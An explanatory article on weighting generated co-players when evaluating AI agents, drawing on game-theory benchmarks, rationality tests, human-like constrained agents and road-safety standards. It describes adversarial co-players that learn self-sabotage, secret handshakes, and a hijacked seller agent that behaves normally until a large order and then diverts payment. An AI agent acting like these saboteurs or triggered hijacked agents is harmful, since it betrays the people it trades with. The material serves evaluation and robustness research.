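# How to weight unusual co-players when evaluating AI agents: diversity and plausibility

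## What does it mean to weight co-players, and why does it change the verdict?

AI agents increasingly buy from sellers, bargain with other companies' software and share tasks with people, and how well they do depends partly on whom they meet. Evaluators therefore test an agent with a range of co-players. Weighting the co-players means deciding how much each one counts in the overall result. This matters most for unusual co-players, which are generated by a computer and behave very differently from anything yet observed in real use. Counting them as much as the others can make an agent look dangerous because of encounters that will never happen, but ignoring them can cause the test to miss a rare co-player that does serious harm.

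The *tested agent* is the agent whose behaviour the evaluator wants to learn about. A *co-player* is any other agent or person it interacts with, as a partner or opponent. The *pool* is the set of co-players in a test. In much current work, an algorithm called a *generator* produces these co-players. The *pool distribution* is how often each kind of co-player appears in the test. It seldom matches the *deployment distribution*, which is how often the tested agent will meet each kind in real use.

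Each pairing yields a number. It can be a payoff, such as points in a game or money saved on a purchase, or it can be 1 if the tested agent failed and 0 if it didn't. In the second case, the average over many pairings is a failure rate.

### Every single score is a weighted sum

Suppose the pool contains *n* kinds of co-player and the tested agent fails at rate *f*ᵢ with kind *i*. An overall failure rate then has the form

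score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Anyone who sums up a test in one such number has used some set of weights, chosen or not.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, built the weights into their definition of social intelligence. They wanted a measure that would apply to animals, people and machines, and they concluded that social intelligence is relative and has no defined value until someone specifies the other agents. To score an agent in a given environment, they multiply the reward it earns with each possible line-up of co-players by that line-up's weight, then add up the results. For line-ups with several co-players, they multiply the members' individual weights, which assumes that co-players turn up independently. Two sellers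 who collude would break that assumption, because they appear together far more often than their separate frequencies imply.

A test with "no weighting" gives equal weight to every co-player the generator produced. An early example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game worth at most 25 points, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2019), in *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi*, built a generator that sorts agents into 400 cells by how often they give hints and how safe the cards they play are, and keeps the best agent it finds in each cell. It found an agent that could score at all in 326 of the cells. They measured performance with strangers as the plain average over these 326 partners. The strongest agent averaged 20.51 points with a copy of itself and 12.47 across the pool.

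Some of those partners were very odd. Fourteen of them played cards that, judging by the hints alone, had on average less than a 5% chance of being playable, and each of the fourteen averaged less than a third of a point when paired with a copy of itself. Each counted as much as a competent partner. Canaan and colleagues conceded that equal weighting "might be undesirable" in practical applications. They cited the size of the pool, the poor quality of the agents in some cells and the similarity of many strategies, but not how often anyone would meet such odd partners.

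### One purchasing agent, four groups of sellers

An invented example shows how much the choice of weights can change a result. A company wants to let a purchasing agent buy its supplies online, and its evaluators generate a pool of seller agents in four equal groups. Ordinary sellers quote a price and haggle a little. Hard bargainers press for every concession but want a sale. Exploiters look for weaknesses in the purchasing agent and profit from them. Self-ruining sellers accept any loss, even bankruptcy, as long as the buyer loses too. The evaluators count a deal as a failure if it leaves the company worse off than no deal.

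| Sellers | Share of pool | Share of deployment | Failure rate | Points added to the score, equal weights | Points added to the score, deployment weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.025 | 0.090 |
| Hard bargainers | 25% | 9.5% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| Exploiters | 25% | 0.49% | 40% | 10 | 0.196 |
| Self-ruining | 25% | 0.01% | 80% | 20 | 0.008 |
| **All** | 100% | 100% | | **30.5%** | **0.48%** |

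Equal weights give a failure rate of 30.5%, which is the chance that the purchasing agent fails with a seller picked at random from the pool. Deployment weights give 0.48%, the chance of failure with a seller picked at random from real use. An evaluator could also report only the worst group, which puts all the weight on the self-ruining sellers and gives 80%, the chance of failure with a seller from that group. All three figures are correct for the same agent.

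Exploiters and self-ruining sellers account for 30 of the 30.5 points in the equal-weight score, although together they make up half a percent of deployment. The deployment-weighted score corresponds to 4,840 failures per million deals: 900 with ordinary sellers, 1,900 with hard bargainers, 1,960 with exploiters and 80 with self-ruining sellers. Even with this weighting, exploiters account for the most failures, though only about one seller in 200 is an exploiter. Whether a rare group is negligible therefore depends on both its frequency and its failure rate.

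Weights can also reverse a comparison. A rival purchasing agent that is warier of every seller might fail with 1% of ordinary sellers, 3% of hard bargainers, 10% of exploiters and 20% of self-ruining sellers. With equal weights, it does far better than the original agent, with a failure rate of 8.5% against 30.5%. With deployment weights, it does worse, at 1.24% against 0.48%, because it fails more often with the sellers it will meet nearly all the time.

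The equal-weight figure also depends on how many co-players of each kind the generator happened to produce. If it had produced three times as many self-ruining sellers and the same number of everyone else, the plain average would be 47%. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes this general problem. Two hundred agents that look different may all test the same skill, and the bias they introduce into an average shows up only afterwards. The paper proposes *Nash averaging*, which takes the weights from the equilibrium of a game played on the test results, so that adding a redundant copy of a co-player doesn't change the result.

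*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that a method that ignores duplicate tasks also leaves no way to weight tasks by importance. This would be a serious problem for the purchasing agent, because ordinary sellers are much alike and a deployment figure needs to reflect how many of them there are. To make the pool resemble deployment, evaluators need to estimate how often each co-player appears in deployment, because removing the distortion due to duplicates is not enough. They can then compute each co-player's importance weight by dividing its deployment frequency by its frequency in the test.

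### When the population changes, so does the ranking

Researchers have seen this for decades in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of two computer tournaments of the game. Tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, won both, and many readers took it for a good strategy in general. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed data from the first tournament, along with some more recent data, and found that tit for tat's success depends on the tournament's design, the criterion of success and the payoff values.

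Tit for tat did worse against larger fields of opponents. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, in which tit for tat never came first. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 45,600 tournaments with random fields of 3 to 195 strategies. Earlier tournament winners were no longer among the top performers once the pool was large enough. Glynatsi and colleagues criticise the habit of testing a new strategy against a few hand-picked opponents and then declaring it the best.

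*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models, makes its choice of population explicit. It covers four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by playing selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. The six entries were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the low-cost model Qwen-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash twice, with and without reasoning. They played the dilemmas with and without added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile. For most of these mechanisms, the researchers ran every possible match-up three times. Tewolde and colleagues hold that such games have no independent standard of performance, and that an agent can only be measured relative to a population. They therefore report three measures, each with its own population.

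The *mean* is an entry's average payoff over all match-ups, which corresponds to a population in which the six entries are equally common. Gemini 3 Flash accounts for two of the entries, so it makes up a third of that population.

An entry's *fitness* is its payoff against the population that remains at the end of a run, after users have had time to switch to whichever models earn more. The calculation uses *replicator dynamics*, a rule from evolutionary game theory under which successful types become more common. All six entries start with equal shares. At each step, the program multiplies every share by *e* to the power of 0.1 times the entry's current payoff, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Small advantages compound, so a steady lead of 0.05 in payoff over the 1,000 steps of a run multiplies an entry's share relative to a rival's by about 148.

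*Deviation ratings* take more explaining. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, start from a coordinator who draws a model for every player, following a joint distribution under which nobody would gain by ignoring the draw and always fielding one fixed model. Game theorists call such a distribution a coarse correlated equilibrium. A model's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who always fields that model instead of following the draw. In equilibrium this change is never positive, so the best-rated models are those that a player would lose least by insisting on. Most games have many equilibria, and Marris and colleagues pick the strictest, in which ignoring the draw costs the most. To find it, they make the largest gain from switching as small as possible, fix that value and repeat the step for the models that remain. Copies of a model leave the ratings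 unchanged. In symbols,

rating of *a* = (average payoff of *a* against the co-players drawn) − (average payoff from following the draw).

The subtracted term is the same for every model a given player could field, so the ranking again depends on a weighted average payoff, with weights from the equilibrium.

The three measures give different results in the public goods game with contracts. Three players each decide whether to put one unit into a common pot, which grows by half before they split it equally. A contributor gets back only half of its own unit, so each player does better by keeping it. Yet everyone ends up with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. Under the contract mechanism, before making this choice, the players propose side payments tied to each other's actions, vote for one proposal and decide whether to accept it.

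In an example run that Tewolde and colleagues plot, Qwen-30B has the second-best payoff while all six entries are equally common and the second-worst once the population has adapted. By then Qwen-30B, GPT-4o and the reasoning version of Gemini have all but disappeared. The averages for the same game and mechanism show a milder fall:

| Entry | Mean | Fitness | Average rank by deviation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
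| Qwen-30B | 1.776 | 1.472 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.642 | 1.498 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.605 | 1.458 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.497 | 1.499 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.261 | 1.360 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.846 | 1.153 | 2.7 |

Here Qwen-30B drops from first by mean to third by fitness and fourth by deviation rating. Claude is last by mean but shares the best rank by deviation rating. These averages are rough because they come from three repeats, and Claude's mean has a margin of ±0.62, so the exact order is not very reliable. The rankings probably shift because Qwen-30B's early success depended on having generous co-players to take from. Its mean of 1.776 is more than full cooperation yields, a level a player can reach only at the expense of others, while Claude on average got less than it would have if nobody had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude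 as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a problem that typically goes away as occasional defectors such as Qwen-30B become rarer.

None of the three populations is an estimate of the co-players an agent would meet in deployment. The uniform one reflects which six entries the researchers chose and were able to run. The adapted one is a forecast that holds only if users follow payoffs. The equilibrium is a theoretical construct.

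Other recent work supports this. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested methods that learn which language model to field in each round of a game. In a market game between two producers, one simple method reached a net gain of 47.7 out of 100 against fixed models and 72.4 against other learning methods. Mammadli and colleagues warn against comparing such figures, because each depends on the opponents faced. In live arenas, where the pool consists of whoever enters, *MINDGAMES* (2026) found after 29,571 games that leaderboards do not consistently measure the same thing across environments. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) concludes that to call one agent better than another, an evaluator has to state the target quantity and the rule for deciding.

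### False alarm and missed danger

Poor weights can mislead in two opposite directions. Suppose the company will use its purchasing agent only if the failure rate is below 1%. An evaluator who reports 30.5% raises a *false alarm*, and the company shelves an agent that would have failed in about one deal in 200. The developers may also train the agent against self-ruining sellers. If they end up with an agent like the warier rival, the equal-weight score improves while failures in real use more than double.

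The opposite error is a *missed danger*. The agent passes with a failure rate of 0.48%, although two in five exploiters beat it. That rate is only as accurate as the estimated frequencies used to calculate it. If exploiters made up 5% of sellers instead of 0.49%, with correspondingly fewer ordinary sellers, the failure rate would be 2.3% and the agent would not pass.

A failure rate also counts every failure equally. Mammadli and colleagues note that expected gain leaves out risk, which matters in high-stakes dealings such as negotiations and auctions, where a single loss can be catastrophic. The self-ruining sellers add 0.008 percentage points to the deployment-weighted score whether each failure costs the company a box of paper or its whole annual budget.

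## What makes a generated co-player implausible?

In the purchasing example, self-ruining sellers made up a quarter of the pool but only 0.01% of deployment. So small a share reflects a judgement that they are implausible, meaning that the company is very unlikely to meet one or anything that behaves like one. People make this judgement on at least five different grounds:

- The co-player is statistically unlike observed behaviour. An evaluator compares it with records of real counterparts and finds nothing close. Such a co-player is *exotic*.
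- It is irrational, because no goal in the game would lead to what it does. A seller that gives money away and gets nothing back, whoever the buyer is, would be irrational.
- It is beyond the ability of any real counterpart. It may react faster than a person can, or use information that no real seller has.
- It has no motive. Behaviour that makes no sense in the game can still serve a purpose outside it, such as driving a competitor out of business. A co-player lacks a motive if nobody would gain from its behaviour, inside the game or out.
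- It is not reasonably foreseeable, a phrase from safety rules. Such rules limit what a designer has to prepare for.

These grounds call for different evidence. An analyst can establish irrationality from the payoffs alone. Distance from observed behaviour depends on which players are in the data, so a new kind of bot will look exotic when it first appears, even if it later becomes common.

### How a search for weaknesses ends in self-sabotage

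One way to generate a hostile co-player is to train it to minimize the tested agent's payoff. This works well in games such as chess, where one side's loss is the other's gain. In a cooperative game, where both players receive the same payoff, the easiest way to hurt the tested agent is to wreck the shared task. The co-player then commits *self-sabotage*, lowering its own payoff to lower the tested agent's.

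In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained such adversaries in a game where two players collect red or green coins and score when they meet and match colours. The adversaries collected no coins, so every agent they attacked scored zero. An agent that had earned 0.98 in training therefore got the same score under attack as one that had earned nothing, and the attack could not be used to tell them apart.

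A search for variety can go wrong in the same way. The method known as adversarial diversity looks for agents that do well in self-play, when paired with a copy of themselves, and badly in cross-play, when paired with each other. Low cross-play is meant to show that the agents have found different strategies. Lauffer and colleagues use a small game to show why it may not. One player chooses a row, the other a column, and both receive the number in the cell:

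| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two teams can each score 1 here, one by playing A and C and the other by playing B and E. If they swap partners, everyone scores 0. If the first team's column player switches from C to D, its own team's score drops to 0.9, and its score with the other team's row player drops from 0 to −1. Suppose the search adds up the two teams' scores and subtracts a quarter of the cross-play scores, the weight used in Lauffer and colleagues' experiments. The switch then raises the total from 2 to 2.15, so the search ranks D above C, even though D scores lower than C whatever the other player does.

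The same thing happened in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped layout, agents from an adversarial diversity search scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play. They scored so low in cross-play because, when paired with a stranger, they blocked the plate dispenser so that no dish could leave the kitchen, not because their strategies had nothing in common. Agents that Lauffer and colleagues trained to stay rational scored 240 in both, which suggests that this layout allows very little real variety in strategy.

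A search of this kind also rewards *handshakes*, in which an agent opens with an arbitrary signal, cooperates with partners that return it and sabotages all others. Its copies return the signal, so self-play scores stay high while cross-play scores collapse. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) uses "secret handshake" more loosely, for any convention that agents develop by training together and that a new human partner doesn't share. Under that definition, the newcomer can fail even if no agent sabotages the game.

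### A test for rationality

Lauffer and colleagues propose a formal test to exclude self-sabotage. A co-player is rational if it is a best response to at least one possible partner, which means that no other policy would earn more with that partner. If *U*(*p*, *q*) is the payoff that policy *p* earns with partner *q*, then *p* is rational when

there is some *q* such that *U*(*p*, *q*) ≥ *U*(*r*, *q*) for every policy *r*.

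The partner *q* need not be the tested agent, and it need not exist anywhere. It only has to be possible.

They illustrate the test with another cooperative game. The tested agent chooses A or B, and the co-player chooses C, D or E. The following payoffs fit the results they report:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the tested agent always plays A. An unrestricted adversary picks E, and both players get −1. But E fails the test because it isn't the best choice with any partner. The co-player would do better with C if its partner plays A, and with D if its partner plays B. If the partner mixes A and B, the better of C and D still gives the co-player at least 0.5 on average.

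D passes because it is the best response to a partner who plays B. D and an agent that always plays A earn 0 together, but only because they are incompatible.

A failure against D is also more useful to a developer than a failure against E. The tested agent gets −1 against E whatever it does, so there is nothing to fix. Against D, it would do better by playing B more often. If it plays B with probability *q*, it earns *q* against D and 1 − *q* against C. The lower of these payoffs is highest when *q* is one half, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against every rational co-player.

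Lauffer and colleagues found a similar incompatibility in the cramped kitchen. An agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with a co-player that moved around the kitchen counterclockwise. The agent had learned to expect everyone to move clockwise. Neither direction is better, and two cooks who both moved counterclockwise would work together well.

### Rational but unrealistic, realistic but irrational

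A rational co-player can still badly harm itself. Lauffer and colleagues study a version of chicken in which two players each choose to give way or press on. If one presses on and the other gives way, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both press on, each loses 10. Pressing on is the best response to someone who gives way, so a co-player that always presses on passes the test, even when the tested agent also presses on and both lose 10.

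The definition also has a gap when no policy can earn anything. In the coin game, never collecting coins is a best response to a partner who never collects them, because no other policy would earn anything either. The saboteur therefore passes the literal test, which was meant to exclude it. Requiring a partner with whom a good result is possible would close this gap. In Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, a training method built on the test did avoid the sabotage.

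Handshakes are harder to exclude. Suppose the players play the game with C, D and E twice, and the co-player starts with C, then plays C again if the partner opened with A, or E if the partner opened with B. With a partner who always plays A, this rule earns 2, the most anyone can earn in two rounds, so it is a best response to that partner and passes the test. E would fail on its own, but it passes as part of this rule because that partner never triggers it. A tested agent that opens with B gets 0 and then −1. A stricter test could require the co-player to keep playing a best response to some partner even after an opening it didn't expect.

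The test can also exclude ordinary behaviour. In another game from the same paper, one option yields 1 whatever the partner does, and another yields 0.9 with one kind of partner and 0 with the other. A co-player that settles for 0.9 is irrational under the test, because it could always have had 1. Real people often settle for slightly less, out of habit or because they haven't noticed the better option, but the definition has no margin for small losses.

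### What human limits look like

People also fall short because they are slow and miss things. Simmons and colleagues studied this in Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft gently. They trained ordinary agents to maximize their score, and then trained *cognitively constrained* agents with the same goal but under limits taken from research on human perception and movement.

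A constrained agent sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, and its key presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect. After each press it needs 120 to 150 milliseconds to recover. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt. At higher speeds, for example, it notices a change in speed only if the change is at least 7 to 11% of the current speed. Each agent has its own mix of these limits.

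Twenty people who were new to the game, all from the researchers' department or colleagues of theirs, flew ten landings alone. The researchers had 45 constrained and 45 ordinary agents fly the same landings, then compared the three groups on 22 flight features. On a combined distance measure, the ordinary agents were 7.41 from the people and the constrained agents were 4.12 from them. Two random halves of the human group were about 1.19 apart.

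| | People | Constrained agents | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Average main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Share of time with no key pressed | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Time taken to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |

The ordinary agents are rational and pursue the game's goal very effectively, but according to Simmons and colleagues no human player could keep up their rate of presses. The constrained agents are closer to people on 15 of the 22 features, but they are still too active and correct a tilt too quickly, so slower reactions and blurred perception account for only part of how people fly.

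The researchers then gave one partner control of the main engine and the other control of the side thrusters. They compared constrained partners with partners from three standard generators. One of these, fictitious co-play, gets its less skilled partners by saving copies of agents before they finish training. Agents trained with fictitious co-play partners averaged 280 with new partners of the same type but about 183 with constrained ones. Every type of agent in the study did worst with constrained partners.

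An agent's results also varied much more across the constrained partners, with a standard deviation above 100 points, against 7 to 29 for partners from the standard generators. A half-trained agent is evidently a poor stand-in for a slow one. The comparison with people used solo play, so we don't yet know whether either is a good stand-in for a human partner. Simmons and colleagues plan a study in which 100 people will play alongside the agents.

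### What designers must expect of other road users

Engineers who build automated vehicles have had to decide which strange behaviour by other road users they need to prepare for. The engineering body IEEE published a standard on this, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. In slides on the draft, IEEE (2022) defined reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition considers whether behaviour is possible and how often it occurs, but not whether it is rational or what motivates it.

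The standard lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model for an automated vehicle must make about other road users in a set of common situations. Most of the assumptions in the slides are limits on movement: the vehicle in front will brake no harder than some maximum, the driver behind will react within some maximum time and brake with some minimum force, and a pedestrian will cross no faster than some maximum speed. Foreseeable behaviour can be illegal, since the situations include pedestrians who cross against the signal and drivers who ignore the right of way.

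The slides give these limits as symbols without values, and IEEE's working group on the standard has since published a separate guide to choosing them. In the studies of pedestrian speed that the slides summarise, averages at crosswalks start at about 1.5 metres per second, one study of jaywalkers found a maximum of 4.6, and another figure, for running jaywalkers, is 12.4. That last figure is about 45 km/h, roughly the peak speed of the world's fastest sprinters. It is technically possible, but a car that allowed for it at every kerb would barely be able to drive through a town. The stated aim of the assumptions is to make vehicles safer without restricting them unnecessarily.

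The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) legally binds vehicle makers in the countries that apply it. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It first came into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. Rules for fully autonomous vehicles followed in June 2026, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

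Under Regulation 157, the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "reasonably foreseeable", but several of its requirements show what a system has to cope with:

- The car in front may brake as hard as it can. The system must avoid hitting it unless that car has just cut in and shortened the gap.
- A pedestrian may walk across the road at up to 5 km/h, even though the system operates only on roads where pedestrians are banned. If the path is clear to see, the system must avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h.
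- Before an ordinary lane change into a lane that looks empty, the system must assume that a car is approaching at the limit of its sensors' range. It must assume that this car is going 30 km/h over the speed limit, or 160 km/h if that is lower.

For cars that cut in, the regulation includes a formula. The system must avoid a collision if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the other car keeps a steady speed, and the time left before impact is more than

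*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. If the other car is 20 km/h slower, this comes to 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 metres. If it cuts in any closer, the formula no longer requires the system to avoid a crash.

To judge whether a collision was preventable, the regulation's guidance compares the automated vehicle with a simulated competent and careful human driver. In one version, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. A collision that this driver could not avoid counts as unpreventable, however common the other car's behaviour is. The guidance notes that an automated system may still be able to avoid some of these collisions.

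These limits don't depend on why the other road user behaves as it does. If the car in front brakes hard, the system has to cope whether the driver has panicked, is staging a crash for insurance money or has handed control to faulty software.

### Four hard cases

The purchasing agent could meet any of these sellers. A confused person sometimes sends an order to the wrong address and has to pay for a second delivery. A buggy bot works normally, except that it accepts any order for more than 999 items and then cancels it, paying a penalty. A spiteful rival sets up a shop that sells the company faulty parts at a loss to delay the company's production. An attacker takes over a trusted seller's agent, which behaves as before until the company places a large order, and then diverts the payment.

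The table applies the five senses to each seller. Rationality is based on the seller's own profit and requires a buyer with whom the seller could make a profit. Foreseeability is defined as in the IEEE slides, because the limits in the road rules have no equivalent here.

| Seller | Like observed sellers? | Rational? | Within real ability? | Does anyone have a motive? | Reasonably foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
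| Confused person | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Buggy bot | Yes, until a large order | Yes | Yes | No | As a type of fault, yes |
| Spiteful rival | Probably not | No | Yes, while the money lasts | Yes | Depends on the company's rivals |
| Hijacked agent | Yes, until a large order | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a type of attack, yes |

The buggy bot and the hijacked agent pass the rationality test for the same reason as the handshake. With buyers who place only small orders, both do everything a good seller would, so each is a best response to such a buyer. The confused person fails the test because an occasional wrong address costs money with any buyer. An evaluator who used the test as a filter would remove the confused person, who is the most ordinary of the four sellers, and keep the hijacked agent, which is under an attacker's control.

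Removing co-players without a motive would be no better, because it would exclude the confused person and the buggy bot, and slips and software faults don't need a motive. Removing exotic co-players would probably exclude the spiteful rival, one of the self-ruining sellers from the earlier example. That may be reasonable if the company has no enemies. But a competitor that would gain more from a halt in the company's production than it would lose on the faulty parts has a financial reason to run such a seller, so the absence of one from past records offers little reassurance.

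## How can generators be held to plausible co-players, and what does that miss?

Researchers have built limits into generators by restricting the co-player's reward, the behaviours it can choose from or the way it learns. They do this because letting a generator run freely and throwing out implausible co-players afterwards works badly when the generator is searching for weaknesses, as the search may turn up little besides self-sabotage. Each limit rests on an assumption about real counterparts, and any real counterpart that breaks the assumption will be missing from the pool.

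### Limits on the co-player's reward

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, present a toolkit for testing how well an agent works with partners it has never met. They assume that a reward function can describe any partner the agent will meet in deployment. A designer first lists events that can happen in the game. In the kitchen game Overcooked, these might include picking up a plate or putting an onion in a pot. The generator then draws random preferences for or against some of these events and trains a partner to maximize

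partner's reward = game's reward + *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*e*ₘ,

where *e*ⱼ is 1 when event *j* happens and 0 otherwise, and *w*ⱼ is the partner's preference for that event.

Wang and colleagues always include the game's own reward in the sum to prevent sabotage, since it gives the partner a reason to complete the task. They also cap the size of each preference, whether positive or negative, and how many preferences can be nonzero, to rule out unusual behaviour.

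A second agent learns alongside the partner for the game's reward alone and becomes an approximate best response to that partner. The toolkit uses these second agents to choose the final pool. It favours partners whose best responses differ, because two partners can look different and still require the same thing of the tested agent. It also adds earlier versions of the chosen partners, saved when they scored about half as much, to represent less skilled players.

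How well the caps protect against sabotage depends on how large they are compared with the game's reward. Suppose a seller earns 10 from a sale and has a preference of −3 against selling to new customers. It will still sell to them, because it comes out 7 ahead. With a preference of −15, it would turn every new customer away. The cap also applies to each event, not to the total over a game. A seller with a preference of +1 for making a counteroffer would, after eleven counteroffers, have earned more from haggling than it could from a sale.

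The method can only produce behaviour that the designer has listed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the events need careful design, are hard to list exhaustively and may not fully represent the partners in deployment. A seller that changes the payment address halfway through a deal will probably not appear in the pool unless the designer has listed that event. The spiteful rival would need a strong preference for the buyer's losses, which the cap rules out.

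### A frozen model of cooperative play

A generator can learn how partners behave from examples instead of relying on a hand-written list of events. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*. Their method, GOAT, trains an agent to cooperate with strangers by repeatedly pairing it with partners it handles badly.

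The researchers recorded 100,000 games of Overcooked between simulated agents, with no human players. They then trained a generative model to compress each recording into a code of 16 numbers and to reproduce a player's actions from that code. Feeding the model a new code produces a new partner, which may blend strategies from several recordings. The researchers then froze the model so that later training could not change it.

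In the second stage, a separate network, the adversary, picks the codes. Each code gives a partner, which plays once with a copy of itself and once with the agent in training. The adversary's reward is the regret:

regret = partner's score with its copy − partner's score with the agent.

The score a partner gets with a copy of itself serves as a proxy for the best score anyone could get with that partner. The adversary learns to pick codes with high regret, while the agent learns to reduce that regret.

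Because of the first term, the adversary gains nothing by choosing a partner that stands still. Such a partner scores 0 with a copy of itself, so if the agent can earn 40 by cooking alone next to it, the regret is −40. A partner that scores 200 with a copy of itself and 60 with the agent has a regret of 140, which makes it a much better choice for the adversary.

Chaudhary and colleagues also tried an adversary that minimized the joint score. It mostly selected codes from one region that produced low-scoring partners, including one that stood still in a corner. The agent trained this way did worse with a model of human play than the agent trained on regret. The partner that stood still came from the same frozen generator, so freezing the generator does not guarantee a useful partner.

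Regret would not be enough on its own either, because a partner that relies on a secret handshake has very high regret. Only the frozen model keeps such partners out, and only if the recorded games contain no handshakes. In a small matrix game, Chaudhary and colleagues trained a model on four cooperative strategies and then moved step by step through its codes. The model produced only those strategies.

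They then tested the finished agents with 40 people recruited online. Each person played six rounds, each with an agent trained by a different method. On one layout, where cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes, the GOAT agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method, GAMMA. On a simpler layout, the two did not differ significantly, possibly because both were close to the maximum score. GAMMA uses the same kind of generative model but draws its codes at random, so the gain on the first layout probably comes from the adversary's search.

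The agents did better with people after training with these partners, which is indirect evidence that the partners are plausible. It is indirect because a partner can be useful to train with without behaving much like a person.

The method's main drawback is that a model trained on cooperative play has no examples of malicious partners to learn from. This hardly matters in a kitchen game with willing volunteers. For the purchasing agent, a model trained on records of honest deals would leave out the exploiters and the self-ruining sellers. Tested only with the other two groups, in their normal proportions, the agent would fail in 0.28% of deals instead of 0.48%, and the evaluator could not tell from the result that anything was missing.

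### Earlier attempts to stop sabotage

Searches for diverse partners have the same trouble with sabotage, and some researchers tried to solve it by keeping agents from recognizing whom they were playing with. CoMeDi, which Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh published in 2023, extends adversarial diversity. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, it adds "mixed-play", in which games start from positions drawn at random from both self-play and cross-play. If an agent can't tell whether its partner is a copy or a stranger, sabotage may hurt its own self-play score. Lauffer and colleagues describe ROTATE, a 2025 method, as mixing self-play and cross-play situations in a similar way.

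Lauffer and colleagues argue that disguise can't solve the problem in general. In the small game, each player makes a single choice and sees nothing beforehand, so there is nothing to disguise, yet a search for diversity still favors D over C.

They also tested CoMeDi in the coin game, where it drove the cross-play score to zero. To check whether this was deliberate sabotage, they changed the game so that both players lost 0.1 for each step either spent on a particular square. The CoMeDi agents learned to incur large losses there in cross-play, while agents trained with Lauffer and colleagues' own method avoided the square. The experiments did not include ROTATE.

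### Rational partners and their manipulators

Lauffer and colleagues' method, Rational Policy Gradient, removes the incentive for sabotage. Each co-player learns only to maximize its own reward, but it trains with a partner called a *manipulator*. The manipulator has the hostile goal, such as lowering the tested agent's score, but never plays with the tested agent. It can only influence what the co-player learns, by choosing how to play with it.

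One round of training goes as follows:

1. The program makes a copy of the co-player and lets it take one or more learning steps towards a best response to the manipulator.
2. The copy plays with the tested agent, and the program records the tested agent's score.
3. The program works out how a small change in the manipulator's play would have changed what the copy learned, and so the tested agent's score. It adjusts the manipulator in the direction that lowers this score.
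4. The real co-player takes an ordinary learning step with the adjusted manipulator.

At the end, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the co-player.

In the earlier game where the tested agent always plays A, the manipulator's best choice is to play B. The co-player then learns D, which earns 1 with the manipulator and 0 with the tested agent. The manipulator can't teach the co-player the self-sabotaging option E, because E is never a best response.

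A co-player that has trained only with its manipulator might behave erratically with anyone else, and a low score would then reflect unfamiliarity. Lauffer and colleagues therefore also train the co-player, still for its own reward, with the agents it will face later. In Overcooked, they gave this training a weight of 0.1. If the weight is too large, the manipulator loses all influence.

In the cramped kitchen, the results for three ways of searching for diverse agents were:

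| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with rational agents | 240 | 240 |

CoMeDi's agents blocked the plate dispenser too, so the disguise had not stopped the sabotage.

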